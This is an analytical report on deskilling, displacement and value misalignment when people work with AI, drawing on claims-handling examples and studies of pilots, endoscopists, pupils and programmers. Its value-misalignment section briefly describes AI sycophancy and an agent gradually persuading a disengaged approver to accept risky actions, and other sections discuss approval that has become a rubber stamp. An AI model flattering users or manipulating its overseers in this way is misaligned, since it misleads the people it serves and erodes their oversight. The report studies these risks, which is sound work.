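# Deskilling, displacement of human decision-makers and value misalignment in human-AI collaboration

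## What the three risks are and where the concern comes from

In human-AI collaboration, an AI system drafts, recommends or acts, and a person directs, corrects or approves what it does. People now do much office and professional work this way, from writing and programming to medical diagnosis. Researchers worry that these people may lose skills or never gain them (deskilling), that they may sign off on decisions they no longer really make (displacement), and that the results may not match their values (value misalignment).

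All of this can happen in one job. A hypothetical claims assessor handles water damage for a home insurer. The policy covers burst pipes but not slow leaks, so most of her work used to be telling them apart. She read the plumber's report, looked for old stains in the photographs, rang the customer and wrote a letter explaining the decision. Now an AI system reads the file first, recommends whether to pay, and drafts the letter. She checks the recommendation and the draft, then presses a button.

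After two years she has become slow at judging photographs on her own because she hardly ever does it. A colleague who joined after the system arrived never learned how. Her manager expects sixty files a day, and the software requires a written reason when she rejects a recommendation but not when she accepts one, so she rejects few. The rejection letters are brisker than hers would have been, and customers with incomplete paperwork get less benefit of the doubt than she thinks they deserve.

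### Losing a skill and never gaining one

Deskilling is losing a skill because AI has taken over the practice that maintained it. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. The assessor is an example of deskilling, and her new colleague is an example of never-skilling. Medical writers have done most to separate the two, but their terms vary. Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, call never-skilling "upskilling inhibition". *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing deskilling and never-skilling together with a third term, mis-skilling, which is when someone learns the AI's errors. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, describe the result of mis-skilling as a flawed competence "that presents as genuine learning".

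Seniority does not determine which of these a person faces. An insurance assessor who has handled burst-pipe claims for twenty years is a beginner if her employer moves her to subsidence claims, and she can fail to learn the new work as easily as any recruit.

The word "deskilling" also has an older meaning, which causes some confusion. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, first define it as a reduction in the skill that a task requires, and then as the gradual erosion of a clinician's own reasoning. The skill a job requires can fall as soon as an employer installs new software, but the worker keeps her own skill for some time afterwards, and may keep it permanently if she practises elsewhere.

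### Who decides: from advice to autonomous action

Displacement is a person's loss of real influence over a decision, whether or not that person still formally makes it. The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, someone who must review or approve a system's proposals before they take effect and can override them, meaning reject or change them. A low override rate does not by itself prove displacement, since a very accurate system gives reviewers few reasons to intervene. The test is whether the reviewer would stop a bad recommendation.

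How much room she has to do so depends partly on the design. Engineers have graded automation since 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for the remote operation of undersea equipment. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the development from that scale to the levels of driving automation that regulators and carmakers use. It adopts a recent scale for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. This scale, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), defines each level by the role left to the user. The levels apply to the water-damage claim as follows.

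| The user's role | How the work divides | The claim |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request | She assesses the claim and asks for a summary of the plumber's report |
| Collaborator | Both plan and carry out parts; the user can take over at any time | She judges the photographs while the agent checks the policy wording |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | The agent assesses the claim and asks how much a missing receipt should count |
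| Approver | The agent works alone except when it is stuck or needs consent to a consequential step | The agent settles the claim and asks her to confirm the payment |
| Observer | The agent makes every decision; the user can watch it or shut it off | The agent pays or declines, and she can read the log |

Advice belongs near the top of the table and autonomous action at the bottom. The step from consultant to approver deserves the most attention. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent at the consultant level may ask what the user wants from a report's format, while an agent at the approver level picks a format and asks the user to approve it. The user consents in both cases, but she has to form a view only in the first. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem for approvers, and they point out that an agent that needs only one easy approval for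 a risky act is about as dangerous as one that needs none.

Some designers reject such scales altogether. National Academies' *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* objects that levels of automation treat control as zero-sum, so that giving the machine more must leave the person with less. When a driver can choose whether to let the car park itself, both the driver and the car have plenty of control. The objection is sound, and it's also possible for a person to have a large formal role but little control. An assessor who must approve every payment may have very little control if she has forty seconds per file and can't see how the system reached its figure. Her place on the scale describes only her formal role, so someone has to check her actual influence separately.

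### Three senses of value misalignment

Value misalignment is a gap between what a person values on reflection and the values expressed in the AI's output, advice or actions. The term covers several situations, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

In the plainest form of value misalignment, the output does not express the user's values. A claims assessor writing to a recent widower would have said she was sorry before telling him that his claim had failed. The system's draft opens with a clause number, and she sends it because it is accurate and she has a long queue of claims. The system's training need not be at fault, since she gave no instruction about tone and the system used its default.

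A tool can also change the user's own views. Suppose the drafts keep treating late reporting as a warning sign, and after some months she begins to distrust people who report late. If misalignment were measured by whether she agreed with the output, it would appear to have fallen, but only because her views had changed. This is why the definition includes the words "on reflection". It compares the output with what she would believe after thinking the matter through, which is much harder to observe than agreement.

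Misalignment can also arise when a developer trains the AI towards something other than what the user wants on reflection. Rewarding a model for answers that users like can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. An assessor who asks whether her reasoning holds up needs to be told about the flaw in it. The insurer, which chose the system she uses, may also have tuned it to close files fast, even if that doesn't serve her needs. This kind of misalignment gets worse where displacement has already set in. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent whose objective conflicts with its user's could gradually persuade a disengaged approver to accept risky actions.

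### Why good results can hide a lost skill

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with AI available, and unassisted performance is how well the same person does it without AI. Employers normally see only the first. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates the immediate output of work from the change in a person's unassisted capability over time using AI, and argues that one cannot infer the second from the first. One reason, from the psychology of learning, is that the effortful parts of a task, such as recalling a rule or finding one's own mistake, are often the parts that produce lasting skill. Handing these steps to a tool, which psychologists call cognitive offloading, can improve the immediate output while removing the practice.

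Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, put the point in a form that a trial can test. In simplified notation, let Y(past, now) be the average outcome of a decision, with 1 for algorithmic help and 0 for none. Their four effects are then:

- immediate effect = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0), the result of getting help for the first time;
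- habituation effect = Y(1,1) − Y(0,1), the difference that long use makes to assisted work;
- global effect = Y(1,1) − Y(0,0), help throughout against no help ever;
- skilling effect = Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), help until now and then none, against no help ever.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. The term Y(1,0), which stands for people who had the tool and then lost it, appears only in the skilling effect, so no quantity of data on assisted work can supply it. Say that assessors who never had the system get 80 claims in 100 right, that long-term users get 90 right with it, and that the same users get 72 right on a day when it is down. The global effect is a gain of 10 and the skilling effect a loss of 8, and a manager looking at output would see only the gain. (The figures are invented.)

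Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 examined how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. They propose a trial design that measures this change by introducing the tool to some participants and withdrawing it from others, both at staggered times.

Even when a skilling effect is measured well, a loss of 8 could mean that experienced assessors got worse or that newcomers failed to improve. Only a test taken before anyone used the tool can separate the two. Fan wants the later test to cover retention and unfamiliar problems, because learning, as distinct from performance, is change that lasts over time and carries over to different conditions. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) judges that people are often more capable with AI and may be less capable without it, but it calls the best-known field evidence for such losses, from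 colonoscopy, contested.

### Braverman and the splitting of skilled work

The worry about deskilling is much older than AI. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, dates it to the late nineteenth century, when factory machinery began to replace human labour on a large scale. Its most influential statement is Harry Braverman's 1974 book *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, which asks why employers break skilled jobs into pieces. *Braverman and Labor and Monopoly Capital* describes the book as the widely acknowledged foundation of labour process theory, a school that studies work under capitalism.

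Braverman argues that splitting a task into steps is harmful only when an employer permanently assigns each step to a different worker. A tinsmith with a large order may mark out all the funnels, then cut them all, then roll them all, and a bookkeeper with hundreds of bills may post them in batches. Both save time and can still do the whole job. Employers divide the steps among workers to reduce labour costs, an explanation Braverman took from Charles Babbage. Babbage observed in 1832 that a manufacturer who divides the work can buy exactly the amount of skill each step needs. A craftsman able to do every step must be paid the rate for the hardest one even while doing the easiest. On Babbage's figures for pin-making, employing only such craftsmen would have more than doubled the cost of labour, at the same speed of work.

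Braverman's other main source was the engineer Frederick Taylor, who wanted managers to control how workers did each task. In 1880 Taylor began metal-cutting experiments that ran for twenty-six years. He varied twelve factors, including the depth of the cut and the shape of the tool, and condensed the results into a slide rule that gave the best settings. His machinists then had to follow instructions derived from the data instead of relying on their own experience. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution and held that employers would extend it to mental work. He thought its purpose was "control over the decisions that are made in the course of work", and therefore saw displacement as an aim of management. The assessor's case looks similar if the insurer built its system from the past decisions of people like her and now gives her the results as recommendations.

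Critics have accused Braverman of nostalgia for craft work, but Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) notes that he had already answered this charge in his introduction. A more serious limit for this report is that his argument concerns what employers have reason to do to jobs. It doesn't measure how fast a trained person's ability fades, and an insurer could let the assessor make the first decision and use the same AI to check her judgement.

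### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a similar worry that did not depend on employers cutting costs. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she considered industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, and argued that automation may enlarge the problems with human operators that designers hope it will remove.

The argument starts with a designer who regards operators as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not automate, and must also watch the machine and take over if it fails. Without the routine work, the operator no longer gets practice. Hand skills deteriorate without use, especially timing. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they build such knowledge only by acting and seeing what happens. An expert who has spent years monitoring may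 therefore have become a novice, and may make the plant oscillate around its target when trying to steady it.

When something breaks, the operator has to take over a process that is behaving abnormally and calls for unusual actions, so the job needs more than average skill from someone who now has less. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been monitoring and must suddenly take over doesn't have that feel for the process.

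Monitoring is no easier, as vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot attend for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. And if a company installed a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, a person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She added, more tentatively, that the first monitors relied on skills they had gained in manual work, which later generations would not have. This problem was named never-skilling four decades later. Her last irony was that the most reliable systems may need the greatest spending on training, since they give operators the least practice.

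The paper is a short argument that draws on other people's experiments, and some of its steps are better supported than others. The half-hour limit on attention was based on laboratory work, while the remark about later generations reported a concern. The argument also assumes that the system will keep needing a person for the cases it cannot handle. As an AI system gets better at hard cases, losing a skill matters less in normal operation, and the argument for keeping that skill depends more on breakdowns and on errors that nobody else would catch.

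*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, in Communications of the ACM, applies Bainbridge's lessons to generative AI almost unchanged: poor vigilance, difficult takeovers, fading skills, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Unlike a control-room operator, the assessor seldom has to act within seconds, and Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they had time. But Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", with alarms to call the operator back. When the claims system mistakes a slow leak for a burst pipe, the draft letter reads as smoothly as all the others, and nothing alerts the assessor that this file needs her attention.

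## How skills decay when AI takes over the practice

Bainbridge inferred that operators who only watch a machine will lose the ability to run the process themselves. Applied to AI, the inference is that when a tool takes over part of a task, the person does that part less often and gets worse at it. *Ontological deskilling*, which surveys how medical writers explain the problem, describes this account as substitution followed by atrophy. Clinicians get less practice, and so fewer chances to discover their mistakes and correct them. The claims assessor who leaves the photographs to the system no longer learns which of her own judgements were wrong.

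Either step can fail to happen. Some people ignore the tool and so keep practising, and some abilities survive for years without use.

### Which parts of a skill fade first

Autopilots took over routine flying long before AI reached offices and hospitals, so aviation has the older evidence. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They varied the level of automation from autopilot control to flying by hand from raw instrument readings, with no computed guidance on where to steer.

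The pilots' control of the aircraft and their scanning of the instruments held up reasonably well. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that pilots without automation have to build a picture of where they are and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work". Research on pilots in the 1970s had found a similar pattern after breaks from flying. Well-learned control movements lasted, but the ability to recall procedures and do calculations faded within months. Bainbridge had expected hand skills to deteriorate as well, but the simulator results suggest that automation harms them less than she expected.

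This preliminary study had few participants and no earlier test of the same people, so it can't show how much skill any of them had lost. Casner and colleagues also thought that pilots' thinking skills might depend on how actively they follow the flight while the automation is on. A pilot who works out the next turn in her head before the autopilot makes it is still practising. If the pattern carries over to AI, the outlook is worse for judgement than for dexterity, because most AI systems take over judgement.

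### Measuring the loss against the right baseline

Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect, which is a deskilling effect when it is negative, compares people who have lost an algorithm's help with people who never had it, at the same moment. A hospital's results from before it bought the AI are a different quantity, and they can stand in for the people who never had help only if nothing else has changed since. A before-and-after comparison therefore measures a sum:

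observed change = deskilling effect + change that would have happened anyway

In the best-known study of AI and skill loss, the share of unassisted colonoscopies in which doctors at four Polish clinics found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after the clinics introduced AI. The size of AI's effect depends on what the rate would have been that winter without it, which nobody could observe. If the rate would have stayed level, exposure to AI lowered it by six percentage points. If it would have slipped to 25.4% anyway, perhaps because of a busier schedule, AI lowered it by three points. If it would have risen to 30%, AI lowered it by more than seven.

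The staggered trial that Wang and Baiocchi propose would supply the missing figure, because in each period it compares people who have just lost the tool with people who have not yet received it. But a trial with five periods has ten schedules, so it needs at least ten clinicians to cover them all, and many more for a precise answer. The design also assumes that a clinician's decisions do not depend on whether her colleagues have the tool, which may not hold in a department where people discuss cases.

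### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and, while withdrawing the camera, checks the lining for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, and patients of doctors with higher rates get fewer cancers later. AI systems for colonoscopy mark suspicious spots on the live video.

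*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before and the three months after four clinics introduced an AI system in late 2021. After its introduction, the system was used on some dates and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers excluded each clinic's first 100 examinations after the introduction to give the doctors time to get used to the system. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

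They found an adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted examinations before the AI arrived and in 145 of 648 afterwards. The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so the data fit anything from a slight decline to a very large one. Adjusted for the patient's age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower after exposure to AI (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

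Critics have focused on what else changed that winter. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, worried most about differences between the two groups of patients. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers detection, but more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age, sex and symptoms hardly moved the odds ratio from 0.70, so those differences do not explain the fall. Differences in the reasons for referral are harder to rule out, because the clinics recorded no reason for 35% of the earlier patients and 40% of the later ones.

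Workload is harder to rule out as a cause. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take patients off their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of about the same length. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. The study has no records of how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which would help to test this. Even those records would leave some doubt, because a doctor who has come to rely on AI may also hurry.

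*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports a further criticism, that the study's other outcomes did not significantly worsen, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The criticism is weak for one of those outcomes, the average number of adenomas per examination. That number fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about a fifth, which is roughly the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, but the sample was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.071). Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed level at about 0.06 per examination. This counts against a broad loss of skill, but advanced adenomas are so rare that the confidence interval stretches from a fall of nearly half to an equally large rise.

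The fall was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female endoscopists and from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men, and chance could explain the men's fall. The clinics with the highest starting rates dropped furthest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, since a group with an unusually good quarter will tend to have a more ordinary one next. That could explain why some groups fell more than others, but not the average fall across all 19 doctors, unless the whole group had been lucky beforehand.

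In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations, a lower rate than the same doctors had achieved without it in the autumn, although the difference was not statistically significant. This is puzzling because a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials had put the usual gain from AI at about eight percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues infer that the doctors' skills had weakened and that AI made up only part of the loss. They add that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI if the skills of doctors in the unassisted arm have weakened too. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking, trial by trial, whether those doctors had used AI before. A simpler possible explanation is that the workload or the waiting-list patients lowered detection both with and without AI, in which case part of the six-point fall would have happened anyway.

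Even if AI did cause most of the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for experts to lose an ability they have used for decades, and Osmani asked whether they had changed their habits instead. A doctor who expects the AI to be back tomorrow may search less carefully today. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. A lapse in attention harms the patient as much as a lost skill would, and the skilling effect includes both, but a doctor could correct a lapse at once, whereas a lost skill takes practice to rebuild. In their reply to letters in the journal, Budzyń and colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating.

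### The Norwegian trial and what it leaves open

Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, also worked on a prospective trial with different results. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000.

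The outcome was the share of examinations with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among the experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). Among the less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% after its removal. Most of this apparent lasting gain arose because the three doctors with the lowest starting rates did few examinations in the last phase. Adjusted for this, the odds ratio was 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34). Pedersen and colleagues concluded that they had observed neither deskilling nor upskilling.

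The trial was too small to rule out a sizeable loss. For the experienced doctors, an odds ratio of 0.76 would mean a fall of about five points, from 28.3% to about 23%, which is close to the Polish figure. Pedersen and colleagues had chosen the sample size to detect a five-point gain while the AI was on. The two studies also conflict less than their headlines do. If we treat their odds ratios for experienced doctors as measuring the same thing, the difference between them has a p value of about 0.07.

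However, the studies differ in both timing and measurement. The Polish doctors worked without AI on days between their days with it, whereas the Norwegian doctors did so after it had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be strongest during exposure and wear off afterwards. The Polish study counted laboratory-confirmed adenomas of any size, while the Norwegian trial counted only growths that doctors judged by eye to be at least 5 millimetres. AI mainly helps doctors find small growths, so their own search for these would be most likely to slacken, and the Norwegian measure would miss it. A loss confined to small growths would fit both studies, including the steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland.

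How much people rely on AI may matter more than either. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues wonder whether they were reluctant to use it. If they kept searching as they always had, they were still practising, so their skills would not have decayed.

The trial also had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI throughout. This matters most for the less experienced group, whose last phase came on average 17 months after their first. They might have improved over that time anyway, so a flat result could hide a loss.

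A longer study from Japan has the same difficulty. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without over three years, at a hospital that had put AI in half of its examination rooms. Unassisted detection did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. But doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, and without a group that never used AI, the study can't show whether they would have improved faster without it.

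The Japanese data also started an argument about whether detection rates measure the right skill. Henry and East, in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), noted that doctors found more large adenomas and invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. They suggested that AI draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura pointed out that there were only 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and that they averaged two centimetres across, too big for AI to make much difference to detection. He thought unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely explanation. Both sides agree that nobody yet knows whether higher detection with AI prevents cancers.

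| | Poland | Norway | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Three months before and after AI arrived | Before AI and after its removal | Trend over three years |
| Unassisted examinations | 1,443 | 3,274 | 2,356 |
| Contact with AI during the later unassisted work | On other days | None | In other rooms |
| Outcome | Any adenoma | Any polyp of 5 mm or more | Any adenoma |
| Unassisted result | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | No significant change | Steady, or rising among high detectors |
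| Main doubt | Workload and patients changed | A five-point loss remains possible | Doctors may have improved anyway |

The three studies make a temporary drop in unaided searching plausible, at least among doctors who switch between working with and without AI. They give little support to the idea that a few months of using AI permanently damages an experienced endoscopist's skills. None of them measured the effects after ten years.

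### Radiology, accounting and other work

The evidence is thinner elsewhere in medicine. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) searched four databases up to August 2026 for studies of doctors working with AI. He based his main findings on nine studies, and only the Polish one tested how well doctors performed without AI after they had worked with it. He classed its result as a "signal", his term for evidence from a single study or a weak design. Sánchez chose his studies selectively and left out the Norwegian and Japanese results, so he may have left out other relevant studies too.

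Radiology shows the gap most clearly. In MASAI, a randomised trial of AI in Swedish breast screening with about 106,000 participants, AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% while cancer detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Fewer readings mean less practice, which is the first step towards skill decay. The published results that Sánchez describes cover cancers, recalls and workload, but not how well the same radiologists read without AI afterwards. Few hospitals will have a reason to test this after such good results.

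The closest thing to a ten-year test is a study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, of accountants who had used an automated system, though not AI, for more than a decade. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, when the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The case is useful because the loss appeared in ordinary work and involved knowing what to do, the kind of skill that faded among the pilots. But it concerns a single group, and a forgotten procedure is easier to relearn than the ability to spot adenomas.

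Other evidence is self-reported. Scientific American also reports that in a survey of US health-care workers, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed AI users over three rounds of questions. The share who regarded AI as a normal tool for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%. The paper interprets users' falling confidence in solving and checking problems as erosion of skill. But confidence is a poor measure of ability, because people who watch an AI solve hard problems every day may come to think less of their own work without getting worse at it.

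### When losing a skill does harm

Many lost skills are not worth keeping. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. It also cites an analysis of more than 400,000 older adults in which technology users had a lower risk of cognitive impairment, though this may be because healthier people use more technology. The paper suggests that generative AI might break this pattern because calculators and notebooks took over calculation and storage but left people to compose their own thoughts. It treats this as a hypothesis with little support so far.

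When the Polish study came out, the computer scientist Allan Tucker objected, "who cares if more cancer is identified". Suppose AI raises detection by 8.1 percentage points over the old level whenever it is on, the average gain in the randomised trials, and exposure to AI lowers detection by 6.0 points whenever it is off. A clinic would then find adenomas in more patients overall than before if it used AI in more than about 43% of examinations. If it used AI in nearly all of them, the loss would hardly show. The assumed gain is doubtful, though, because the Polish doctors did no better with AI than they had done before without it.

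van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, prefer to speak of skill reallocation. A doctor who spends less effort scanning each frame can spend more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding what to do about a growth. They argue that this becomes unsafe only when institutions let go of the abilities that people need if the automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading". Their remedies include regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of work with and without it.

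The harm from lost skills is easiest to understand when the AI tool becomes unavailable. Catherine Menon, another of the experts the Science Media Centre consulted, mentioned cyber-attacks and failing IT systems. A hospital may also decide to drop a tool, as Zhou's did after a three-month trial showed no improvement in detection. The harm depends on how suddenly the tool is lost and how quickly the skill returns. An accountant can look up a forgotten procedure, but a pilot whose automation fails on approach has to know immediately where the aircraft is.

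A misleading system is harder to deal with, because the person has to notice that something is wrong. The AI used in colonoscopy marks what it detects but doesn't show what it has missed, so a doctor who waits for the marks can't catch its omissions. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in a letter published alongside one by van de Sande and colleagues, point out that current systems don't warn the doctor when part of the lining is out of view or the camera is being withdrawn too fast. The doctor's technique therefore still limits what the AI can find, and if that technique declines, results with AI will too.

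So a skill is obsolete only if the tool's results no longer depend on it and someone or something else can catch the tool's mistakes. Long division meets both conditions, since a second calculator can check the first. The claims assessor can safely forget how to lay out a rejection letter, but she still needs to be able to tell an old stain from a new one. Without that skill, she can't know when the system has mistaken a slow leak for a burst pipe, and her approval adds nothing to its recommendation.

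## How skills fail to form when learners use AI

The claims assessor learned to tell old stains from new ones partly by making mistakes. She judged a stain's age from a photograph, and sometimes the plumber later told her that the pipe had been leaking for months. Her colleague, who joined after the AI system was introduced, sees the system's assessment before forming a view. The colleague does not yet have this skill to lose, so the question is whether it can still develop.

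### What a ready answer takes away

In the older routine the assessor had to produce an answer from what she already knew, and that effort strengthened her memory of it. Her errors showed where her understanding was wrong, and the plumber told her what to change. A ready answer removes both the effort and the errors, because the learner no longer attempts her own. She still gets some feedback, since she sees the right answer, but she doesn't find out whether she would have reached it. She can make up for this by working out why the answer is right, as a student does with a worked example in a textbook. Differences in how often people do this may explain much of the disagreement in the evidence.

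A trial with programmers shows the role of errors most clearly. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several jobs at once. None had used it before. A random half could consult a chatbot that had access to their code and would write the whole solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

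The developers with the chatbot averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company behind the study. The gap is about three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that chance could explain. But the chatbot did help people finish, since four of the 26 developers without it ran out of time on the second task and nobody with it did.

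The newsletter Engineer's Codex points out that developers working without AI encountered a median of three errors, compared with one for those using it. The gap in quiz scores between the groups was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain faults in code, and narrowest on reading code, which both groups had done during the tasks. This fits the idea that people learn to fix errors by encountering them, but the evidence is only suggestive because Shen and Tamkin did not plan the comparison in advance or control how many errors each person encountered. Weak debugging skills would be a problem because developers need them to check code written by AI.

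### High practice scores, lower exam scores

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes more sharply between doing a task and learning it, because it tested pupils on matching problems with and without help. The experiment involved nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and they then sat an exam without notes or devices. Every exam problem closely matched a practice problem, and the scores from both practice and exam counted towards the pupils' grades.

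Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. A third group had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but came with the teachers' solutions, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. The researchers assigned whole classes to the three groups, matching the groups on observable characteristics and working around the timetable. The school had placed pupils in these classes at random, so chance still determined which pupils got which tool. The scores in the table's chatbot rows are the average score of the pupils without AI plus the estimated effects.

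| Practised with | Practice score | Exam score, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The 5.4-point fall for GPT Base is the "17% reduction" that people usually quote, measured against a low starting score. Given the standard error, the true loss could be anywhere from about one point to about ten.

GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores unchanged. It avoided the harm, which is why the result can be called a success, as it often is, but its hints helped pupils solve the problem they were working on without making them better at the next one. Pupils who used GPT Tutor still thought they had done significantly better on the exam, and those who used GPT Base did not notice that they had done worse. Both chatbots also narrowed the gap between strong and weak pupils during practice, but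 the gap returned in the exam.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch" and skipped the thinking, whether or not its answers were right. Pupils could also have learned mistakes from the chatbot, which was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it the pupils' favourite question, "What is the answer?" It raised practice scores by 36 points on problems that it always solved. On problems where its reasoning was always wrong, pupils with GPT Base scored about nine points below pupils with no AI, which is consistent with copying. But exam scores were only weakly related to these errors in reasoning.

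That conclusion matters because newer models seldom get school mathematics wrong, so if errors caused the harm, it should have disappeared by now. But the evidence for the conclusion is weaker than the evidence for the headline result. For a practice problem that GPT Base always solved correctly, the estimated exam loss is 3.5 points, and chance could explain a loss of that size.

### Giving up sooner

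Someone who fails to solve a problem without help may lack the skill or may have stopped trying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two by giving people a "skip" button. They recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments and paid each a flat fee, with no penalty for wrong answers.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems. Some had the chatbot GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the answer. The chatbot was then removed without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone. The chatbot group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 73% and skipped 11%.

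Those figures overstate the effect because the study removed the weakest people from the control group but left them in the AI group. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, on the grounds that such people could not do basic fractions. But people in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group and only six of the 191 in the AI group.

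Liu and colleagues ran a second, larger experiment with 667 people to address this problem. Everyone took a three-problem test before any AI appeared, and the researchers based exclusions on that test, which removed similar shares of both groups. The control group also had a sidebar that later disappeared, though it contained no new information. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71% of problems and the control group 77% (p = 0.02). The AI group skipped 10% of problems and the control group 7%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.24). This better-designed experiment therefore supports a modest drop in unaided performance, but it doesn't establish a loss of persistence on fractions.

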